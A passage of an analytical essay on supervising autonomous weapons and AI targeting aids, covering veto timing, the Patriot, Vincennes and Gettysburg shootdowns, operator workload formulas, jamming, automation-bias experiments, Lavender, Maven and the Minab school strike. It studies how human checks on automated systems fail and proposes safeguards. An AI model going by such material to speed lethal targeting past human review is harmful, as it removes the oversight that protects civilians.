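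This is a strong objection, but it does not show that autonomous weapons should attack vans. An army may still attack a van full of soldiers if a person has identified that particular van. The restriction only prevents the army from releasing a munition to search for any van, which would usually lead to an attack on civilians because nearly all vans carry them.

A less obvious weakness is that "nature" is a legal category, which may not match any difference a sensor can detect. An army supply lorry may be military by nature, yet have the same chassis, engine and heat as a civilian lorry. The restriction deals with objects whose status changes, but it does not reduce *f*, the chance that the munition mistakes one object for another. It also does not ensure that every match is a lawful target. A tank on a plinth in a town square is a war memorial, and an armoured ambulance with a red cross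 is protected although it belongs to the army. A regulator would do better to require both that the target be military by nature and that tests show its sensor pattern to be rare among the civilian objects in the area.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would have restricted these weapons to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. The ICRC treats this as a version of the limit it wants, although the draft did not use the usual legal term, "military objective", or mention "nature". Read literally, "objects" would also have excluded soldiers as targets, so the wording might have achieved much of the anti-personnel ban without an explicit prohibition. By July 2026, the draft contained neither this restriction nor a ban on targeting people.

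In its August paper, the ICRC acknowledged that its proposals went beyond existing law and argued that the elements would otherwise only restate that law. Going beyond the law made agreement unlikely. The United States, which opposed even the "anticipated and limited" rule, told the United Nations meeting on 2 September that it could not accept paragraphs that misstated IHL or exceeded the group's mandate.

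Human Rights Watch's account of what the final text achieved includes neither of the ICRC's limits. It mentions restrictions only on systems that cannot comply with the law. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, calls on states to revisit the ban on targeting people. Under the current elements, a government that wants to use munitions that search for soldiers or vans has to justify each use under the general rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

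## Supervising a weapon while it operates

Limits set before launch do not help if a bus unexpectedly stops beside a rocket launcher. When a munition has a radio link, its operator can still call off the attack. To do so, the operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide to intervene and send the order in time for the munition to receive it and carry it out.

### How long a veto takes

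Suppose those five steps take a trained operator 5, 15, 10, 3 and 2 seconds, so a veto takes 35 seconds in all.

A missile that skims the waves stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is about 28 km away. If the ship has to fire before the missile comes within 7 km, the crew has 70 seconds against a missile flying at 300 metres a second, but only 30 against one flying at 700. A loitering munition is much slower. Say it recognises a truck from 2 km away, dives at 50 metres a second, and can turn away until it is 200 metres from the truck:

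| Situation | Time available | Left after a 35-second veto |
|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s | 70 s | 35 s |
| Missile at 700 m/s | 30 s | 5 s too late |
| Munition that dives at once | 36 s | 1 s |
| Munition that circles for two minutes first | 156 s | 121 s |

In the third row, an operator who glanced once at another screen would be too late. In the last row, the munition and operator are the same, but the munition circles while the operator thinks, a delay that is not possible with an incoming missile.

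The times for the missiles are upper limits, because a defensive system in automatic mode may fire before the last useful moment. If it fires two seconds after it displays the target, the crew has two seconds to object, however far away the missile is. Requiring the crew to authorise each shot instead leaves the ship undefended if they decide too slowly.

Even a long window for intervening is useless if the operator has only the mistaken software's display to judge by. This was a large part of the problem in the two Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

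### The Patriot shootdowns

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, recalls that the Army's first guidance was not to use automatic mode, because the software could not reliably handle ambiguous situations. The Army came to depend on automatic mode after using it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991.

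On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, the Tornado's descent fitted the classification criteria, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world.

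The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sent a coded radio signal, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery could have tried a second type of code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

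The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the 35 seconds in the example above. They followed their rules of engagement and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The inquiry thought if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

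Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley describes how they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. A few days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order allowed the launchers to fire, and the first available one did. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, which the interceptor destroyed.

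In the Tornado case, the crew did not understand what they were seeing. In the F/A-18 case, the crews and machines obeyed the officer's order, but it did not have the effect he intended. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. It is hard to disagree, although a different officer might have remembered which mode the batteries were in.

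The inquiry and the board led to several changes. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. The Army later added checks to the chain of decisions before a launch and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that the Army did not lengthen training substantially, and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script. In his view, a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

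### Correct data and a mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, but a sailor repeatedly reported that it was descending and gaining speed.

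Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the ship's detection of the airliner and the decision to fire, but the captain learned of a possible threat only about four minutes before the decision. He spent most of that time fighting Iranian gunboats, with his display set to follow them. His air-defence adviser passed on the report that the airliner was descending but did not look at the readout on his own console, which would have shown it climbing. The adviser told investigators that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

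The crew already expected an attack, because intelligence had warned of one that weekend and an operator had picked up an IFF code that Iranian F-14s used. The code may have come from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left, because the operator's equipment did not follow a moving target automatically. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes the chief investigator's conclusion that "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

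Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it settled the decision, since a climbing aircraft at that range could still have attacked. The head of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. The chairman still recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large displays and to separate crucial information from the rest.

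Letting Aegis decide might not have saved the airliner. The software would have got the altitude right, but its designers had not built it to identify aircraft types. Even without the F-14 label, the airliner would have remained an "unidentified assumed hostile" that was approaching and not answering warnings.

### Cases from the past two years

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles and drones, fired at two of the carrier's own F/A-18s. Its crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile. The cruiser's first missile destroyed that jet after both aviators ejected, and its second passed a plane-length or two behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation, published a year after the incident. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The ship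 launched both missiles within about a minute, but the watch officer who received the reports did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

As with the Tornado, the crew relied on IFF equipment without knowing that it had failed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the data link between ships and aircraft had also dropped out repeatedly, and that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. The Navy traced some of the IFF problems to software used across the fleet and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. It also held the captain responsible, concluding that his decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent".

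When IFF equipment fails, a friendly aircraft looks much like an enemy one, because neither replies. A display that showed "identification not working" would give a crew a reason to hesitate, which neither the Patriot crew nor the cruiser's crew had.

Two friendly-fire incidents from 2026 are weaker evidence about automation, because people can shoot at their own side without much help from software. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American jets in March to Kuwaiti air defences. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down an American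 F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, and the investigation is still open.

### How many systems one person can supervise

An operator who handles one munition comfortably may be too late for the fifth. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a formula that engineers call fan-out:

number of systems = (*N* + *I*) / *I*

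*N* is the time a system can be left alone before it needs attention, and *I* is the time each intervention takes. If a munition can fly alone for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 15 seconds, one operator can supervise at most (60 + 15) / 15 = 5 munitions. While the first munition flies alone for a minute, the operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other four.

Five is an ideal upper limit, because it assumes that the operator is busy every second and always turns to the right munition at the right moment. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. Seventy per cent of five is 3.5, so a cautious army would assign each operator no more than three munitions.

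They also add *W*, the time a system spends waiting because the operator is busy elsewhere or has not noticed that it needs help:

number of systems = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1

With an average wait of 15 seconds, the limit falls from five to three. Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea in a simulation in which each operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators had lost track of the situation. The prediction still fell by 36 per cent when the drones were so automated that operators dealt only with exceptions. With an armed munition, the bus may pull up during a half-minute wait for the operator's attention.

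Experiments have not established a single number of robots or missiles that one person can safely supervise. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early simulated search in which adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns, though the experimenters thought this figure depended heavily on the task. When 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, their performance and situational awareness were markedly worse with 16.

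A sudden change in the number of weapons can also affect how well an operator supervises them. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people online a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more reduced it. The task was much simpler than judging a target and did not involve combat. Still, the result suggests that an operator who can watch twelve munitions may not be ready when another twelve appear on the same screen.

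The formula does not seem to apply to swarms. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines field exercises at US Army urban training sites. In the last exercise, one commander supervised more than 100 air and ground vehicles. According to Oregon State University, the commander chose a "play", as an American football quarterback does, and made small adjustments instead of steering each vehicle. *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (Mobility Engineering Technology) reports that commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions.

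*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that this is possible because one command can go to many robots, which makes the interaction time for each very short. If a 15-second command moves 20 drones, the interaction time is 0.75 seconds per drone, and the formula gives a limit of 81 drones.

But a commander cannot check targets this way. If forty munitions find forty different trucks, the commander has to look at each truck separately. At 15 seconds per truck, that takes ten minutes, and the munitions may all be ready to dive within one minute. The formula also assumes that requests for attention are spread out, but munitions running the same software may all need attention at once if they fly into the same snowstorm. The exercises are good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots, but they do not show that one person can decide whether each of 100 attacks should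 go ahead.

### What jamming does to supervision

A jammer can cut the link between the operator and the munition in either direction. If it blocks the video, the operator cannot see the bus. If it blocks the commands, the operator may see the bus but be unable to stop the munition. The designers have to decide in advance whether a munition that loses its link will carry on, circle, return or disarm itself.

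Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones so heavily that both have built drones that can finish an attack without a link to the pilot. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module that takes over for roughly the last 500 metres, after a pilot has picked the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Armies at war will be reluctant to give up that improvement.

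At 100 km an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in about 18 seconds. The pilot cannot call off the attack during that time, but saw the target and its surroundings moments before. People fire guided missiles under much the same conditions.

Other drones fly unsupervised for longer. After Ukraine attacked Russian airbases on 1 June 2025 with drones hidden in lorries, its security service, the SBU, said that some had lost their signal and continued under AI control along a planned route to designated targets. Nobody could call those drones back, but the SBU had chosen parked military aircraft in advance, so the risk of hitting something unexpected, such as a bus, was fairly small. The same month, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets itself. If that is right, a V2U that loses its link can attack a target that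 no person has judged. The agency had examined the drone's hardware, but that cannot establish how often Russian crews let it select targets itself.

Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, so the pilot can watch the video feed and call off the attack until impact. Fibre is therefore an alternative to autonomy as a response to jamming, although it adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break.

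### What a rule could require

A regulator could set a *minimum decision time* between when a system displays a target and when it fires. Armed forces object that this would slow their response, and for missile defence they are right. A 35-second wait would mean losing the ship in the second row of the table. Even Hawley, a critic of Patriot, accepts that a mass attack by ballistic missiles could overwhelm crews who had to approve each shot. He also thinks the Air Force's approval rule in 2003 effectively took Patriot out of the fight, though luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

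So a rule would need an exception for incoming missiles. But if the software's classification alone could trigger the exception, the exception would have covered both Patriot shootdowns, because the system labelled one aircraft a missile and, in the other case, reported a missile that was not there. It would be safer to require other evidence too, such as confirmation from a second radar, working IFF equipment, or airspace that commanders have closed to friendly and civilian aircraft.

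The objection is much weaker for a munition that can circle, because waiting two minutes uses some fuel but the munition can keep following the launcher if it drives off. Waiting is dangerous when the launcher is about to fire on a town. A commander could then shorten the wait and record the reason, which is better than applying the time limit for the most urgent attack to every attack.

A *maximum number of systems per operator* increases staffing needs more than it slows attacks. With a limit of five, an army needs eight operators for forty munitions. The limit would make more sense if it applied to attacks awaiting a decision instead of munitions in the air. An operator who needs 15 seconds for each target can judge four a minute when working without pause, and just under three when busy 70 per cent of the time. Any number of munitions could search, and those awaiting a decision would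 circle until an operator was free. This would slow down a mass attack on launchers that were about to scatter, but dropping the limit would save time only by having operators look less carefully at each target.

A *safe default on loss of link* raises a different problem, because the enemy chooses when to jam. If every munition disarmed itself at the first interference, a cheap jammer would protect every launcher. The default could instead depend on what a person had already decided. A munition whose operator had confirmed the target seconds earlier could finish its dive, while one still searching would have to climb away, try to reconnect and then disarm itself. An army would lose some attacks under this rule, particularly deep behind enemy lines. It could recover some of them by using fibre-optic links or better radios, or by choosing fixed military targets before launch.

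*Measured handover drills* would take up no time in combat. An Army general described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", so an announced drill at the start of a shift would measure very little. Examiners should insert a false track late in the shift without notice, sometimes with the identification friend or foe (IFF) system switched off, and measure the time until the crew has given a correct order and the weapon has obeyed it. They should also include real threats, or crews will learn to pass by vetoing everything. The average time would hide the slow responses, which matter most. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that crews miss the deadline less than one time in 20 takes about 60 drills without a miss. An army that cannot spare the time for them has no good evidence that its operators can stop the weapon.

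## Checking the recommendations of AI targeting aids

When an AI targeting aid recommends a strike, an officer must approve it first, so a slow decision delays the strike instead of letting it go ahead. But the officer's approval protects civilians only if he can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one.

### From sensor data to a ranked list

Armies want targeting aids because their sensors record far more than anyone can watch. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The US military's main targeting aid, Maven, which the software company Palantir builds, had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

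An aid of this kind might put a rocket launcher on an officer's screen as follows:

1. *Gathering.* The software brings drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports together on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 sources.
2. *Detection.* Image-recognition models search the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a launcher. Maven's boxes are yellow.
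3. *Matching.* The software links the object to other records, such as a radio signal from the same farm an hour earlier.
4. *Ranking.* It sorts the candidates by some mixture of confidence and importance.
5. *Choosing a weapon.* It suggests aircraft or missiles for the strike and compares their distance, fuel and time to the target.

An officer may wrongly assume that the top entries on the list are the most certain identifications. Suppose the software ranks objects by multiplying the probability that it has identified each one correctly by the object's military value. A possible launcher with a probability of 60 per cent and a value of 10 scores 6 and ranks above a supply truck with a probability of 95 per cent and a value of 5, which scores 4.75. Entries can also come from a database instead of a live camera, in which case their labels may be years old.

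Maven's users can open the underlying images, check the label and order the strike without leaving the program. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those transfers were slow and must have introduced mistakes, but each one gave somebody another look at the target.

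CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. CSIS does not report how many of the software's labels are wrong, or how many of those errors people notice.

### The arithmetic of review

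Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong, a share that depends partly on the base rate. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors lets 20 through, and one who catches 20 per cent lets 80 through. In general:

wrong targets approved = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Here *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *c* is the reviewer's catch rate. Reviewers also reject some correct recommendations, which matters for judging how well they discriminate:

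| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Right targets rejected | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Catches 80% of errors, rejects 5% of right targets | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Catches 20% of errors, rejects 5% of right targets | 80 | 45 | 8.6% |
| Rejects one in five at random | 80 | 180 | 10% |

The reviewer in the last row doesn't look at the screen, yet catches as many errors as the reviewer in the row above. An army therefore has to measure both rates to know what its reviewers contribute.

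A good reviewer cannot make up for a large enough increase in the number of recommendations. If the aid makes 10,000 recommendations and 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors lets 200 through, twice as many as the shorter list would have produced with no review. A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80 per cent of the errors would let through only four of the shorter list's 100 errors. If both look at the same blurred image under the same label, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed.

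### What experiments have found

Research on automation bias began largely in aviation. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some students had only instruments, while others also had a computer that warned them of events and recommended actions. When the computer failed to warn of an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

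Research in medicine comes closer to measuring how often professionals catch wrong recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 20 per cent of those scans correctly, and the most experienced about 45 per cent. Radiologists at every level of experience scored around 80 per cent when the suggestion was right. Their work differs from targeting, but they missed these errors despite having the original image in front of them and years of training in reading such images.

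Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment with a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictures showed a friendly or an enemy aircraft, judging by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice pictures, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more, in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds the participant then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

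People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Those who knew least about AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice. This rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But some switches were from a wrong answer to a right one, so the switching rate does not measure how often people catch errors. The participants also got only about 53 per cent of the practice pictures right, when guessing would have given 50, so it may have been sensible for them to take advice.

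Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier pictures, which participants could check for themselves. When the AI advice was wrong, their statistical model put the chance of switching to the wrong answer at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. (The paper also gives rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these count rounds with correct advice in the total.)

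This is encouraging, but it does not mean that cadets would catch 92 per cent of a targeting aid's errors. They wrote down their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer using Maven may see the yellow box first. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the software could not switch to it, but in a real review that mistake would go through. About half of the advice was wrong, which may have made attentive cadets suspicious, and the survey took around 12 minutes.

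The experiment also does not show that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the public, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI had become much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right during practice against the public's 52 per cent, although the model adjusted for that.

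They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that distrust of algorithms is much more common than automation bias. The counts cast doubt on this. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about the number expected if it included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, many of the supposed rejections were cadets keeping a first answer that was already correct.

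### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's army was using a program called Lavender to find people to attack in Gaza. The program rated how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It marked 37,000 potential targets, according to a Guardian report that Nover summarises in *Israel's lethal AI*.

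According to an extract in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army did not require officers to check why the program had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man. Another, quoted in Common Dreams, said that officers made checks at first but eventually came to rely on the system.

According to +972, the army arrived at the error rate of about 10 per cent by checking several hundred people the program had marked. If that rate is right, about 100 of every 1,000 names were wrong. Confirming that a target was male would catch a woman whom the program had confused with a fighter because she used his old phone, but not a male civilian with a fighter's name. If ten of the 100 wrong names belonged to women, confirming the target's sex would catch 10 per cent of the errors, however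 carefully the officer did it.

The Israeli military disputed this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), its position was that the data were only advisory and people made the key decisions. The military did not deny that Lavender existed, but in a statement to the Guardian it denied using an AI system to identify militants and described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

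Later evidence has weakened the narrower part of that denial. The Guardian found a recording of a February 2023 talk in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find members of Hamas. He also insisted that people made the decisions, so his talk supports the claim that the military had such tools, but not the claim that officers approved their output without proper checks.

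The 20-second figure remains in dispute. Kahn and colleagues think operators probably had more than seconds to decide on a strike. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The two accounts are compatible, since a commander who accepts one wrong name in ten may also accept a very short review. Settling the dispute would require the military's logs from the program, showing how long operators spent on each name and how many names they rejected.

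### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Maven played a large part. Senior American officials said it helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. RTÉ reports that he also said people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

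A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer to check each one, because planners can prepare targets long before a war and many people can work at once. Ten teams sharing the work would have had over 14 minutes for each target. The Pentagon has not said how long its reviewers spent, so the pace is a reason to ask about the reviews but does not show that they were poor.

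The role of language models is less clear. Maven included Claude, a language model from Anthropic. According to Hvylya, the Washington Post cited people familiar with the system in reporting that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both reports may be right if other models find the objects and Claude sorts and summarises the results. Public accounts do not show how often officers relied on such summaries. A summary can introduce an error, for example by leaving out an analyst's doubt, and an officer who doesn't open the original report cannot notice it.

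On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults. A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible and that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data were out of date, according to several news reports that Just Security summarises. The school had once been part of a naval compound. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite pictures show it had its own entrance by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

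Reports from unnamed officials suggest that the military had several chances to find the mistake:

- An analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder describes.
- A separate surveillance tool also picked up the changes, but nobody transferred its findings to the target database.
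- The target-development software displayed warnings to check old intelligence again. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored them for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.

None of this establishes that AI chose the school. Investigators considered whether AI models were to blame, but the published accounts point to an old database entry that people failed to correct. A targeting aid could still have made things worse by turning that entry into a strike faster than anyone checked it. O'Connor reports that former officials think the software largely worked and that people may be unable to keep up with it. If CNN's sources are right, however, senior commanders in the Minab case decided to go ahead without the checks, rather than missing the warnings because they were overloaded.

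Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, reported in July that Central Command had held the investigators' report since April without publishing it. It had also restricted access to their interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. An official said the report was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

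Evidence from an earlier campaign is also discouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the first use of Maven's AI in American strikes in Somalia. He found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the software's contribution to the increase is unclear. Still, the increase counts against the claim that better software automatically means fewer civilian deaths.

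### Ways to raise the catch rate

*Independent evidence for each target* would have been the most useful remedy at Minab, where a recent satellite picture might have shown the play area. The evidence must come from a source that does not share the original mistake. Two programs that both read "naval base" in the same database count as one source. An officer could also identify the object from the image before the software reveals its label, as the cadets did. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using decisions about ingredients in meals. People relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. They still relied on wrong suggestions to some extent, and they disliked the designs that worked best.

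*Displayed uncertainty* has helped pilots. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had 30 flying instructors use an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. All of them knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw its current confidence. That half stalled less often and was quicker to abandon a response that wasn't working. But a confidence display helps only if it is accurate. In the West Point experiment, cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as good judgement, although in their experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other.

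The display should also show the date when old intelligence was last checked. Judging by Minab, a warning is probably not enough if a commander can dismiss it. Software could instead block approval until someone records a new check or a named commander signs a statement explaining why there was no time for one.

*A minimum review time* requires few staff. Five minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations comes to about 83 hours, or seven officers on twelve-hour shifts. Most armies capable of striking 1,000 targets in a day could probably spare seven people. But an officer can spend the five minutes looking at the wrong information or doing something else. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues included a 30-second wait, but its main result combined the wait with the other designs, so it is weak evidence that a delay helps by itself.

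*Planted test errors* are the only direct way to measure a catch rate during normal work. Airport security uses a similar method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. In targeting, software would insert wrong recommendations into the list and cancel each one as soon as the officer decided. The software would need very reliable safeguards, since a fault could send a real missile at a planted target. If officers caught 80 of 100 planted errors, the army could be fairly confident that their catch rate for errors of that kind was between 71 and 87 per cent.

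Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching pictures for an object missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Reviewers may similarly miss a larger share of errors as better software makes errors rarer. In an experiment with 24 students running a simulated process plant, Jennifer Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) found that students who had seen an aid fail during training checked it more, though not always enough. But frequent planted errors raise the catch rate they are meant to measure, so an army that stops planting them should expect the rate to fall.

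*Logged rejection rates* can expose a very weak review without planted targets. If an earlier audit found that 10 per cent of an aid's recommendations are wrong, and officers reject only 1 per cent, they cannot be catching more than a tenth of the errors. A high rejection rate is much weaker evidence of a good review, because officers may be rejecting good recommendations. Setting a rejection quota would be a mistake, since officers could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random. Logs might also make officers more careful. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance.

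Most of this evidence comes from students, pilots and members of the public. None of these experiments tested officers reviewing real strike recommendations, and armies that have run such tests have little reason to publish a poor result.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) proposes a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account whenever a strike causes grave civilian harm. At Minab, the pause could have been limited to targets with equally old data, which would have addressed the reported fault without halting the whole campaign. It would have come too late for the school, but it might have prevented similar errors in the months of bombing that followed.

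### Why the 2026 elements leave targeting aids out

The UN expert group's mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons. A targeting aid falls outside paragraph 25 of the elements because a person decides whether to attack, unless the aid is part of a larger system that can attack by itself. The group's May 2025 draft called for measures against automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. Those measures would have applied to the crew of a munition that searches for launchers, but not to an officer working through 1,000 recommendations from Maven.

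One argument for covering targeting aids is that the danger the group has been discussing extends to them. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports Stop Killer Robots' view that the central question is how to preserve the quality and substance of human decisions. By that standard, an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds deserves at least as much attention as a commander who releases a munition over a valley she has watched for a week. Targeting aids also influence far more strikes than most autonomous weapons do.

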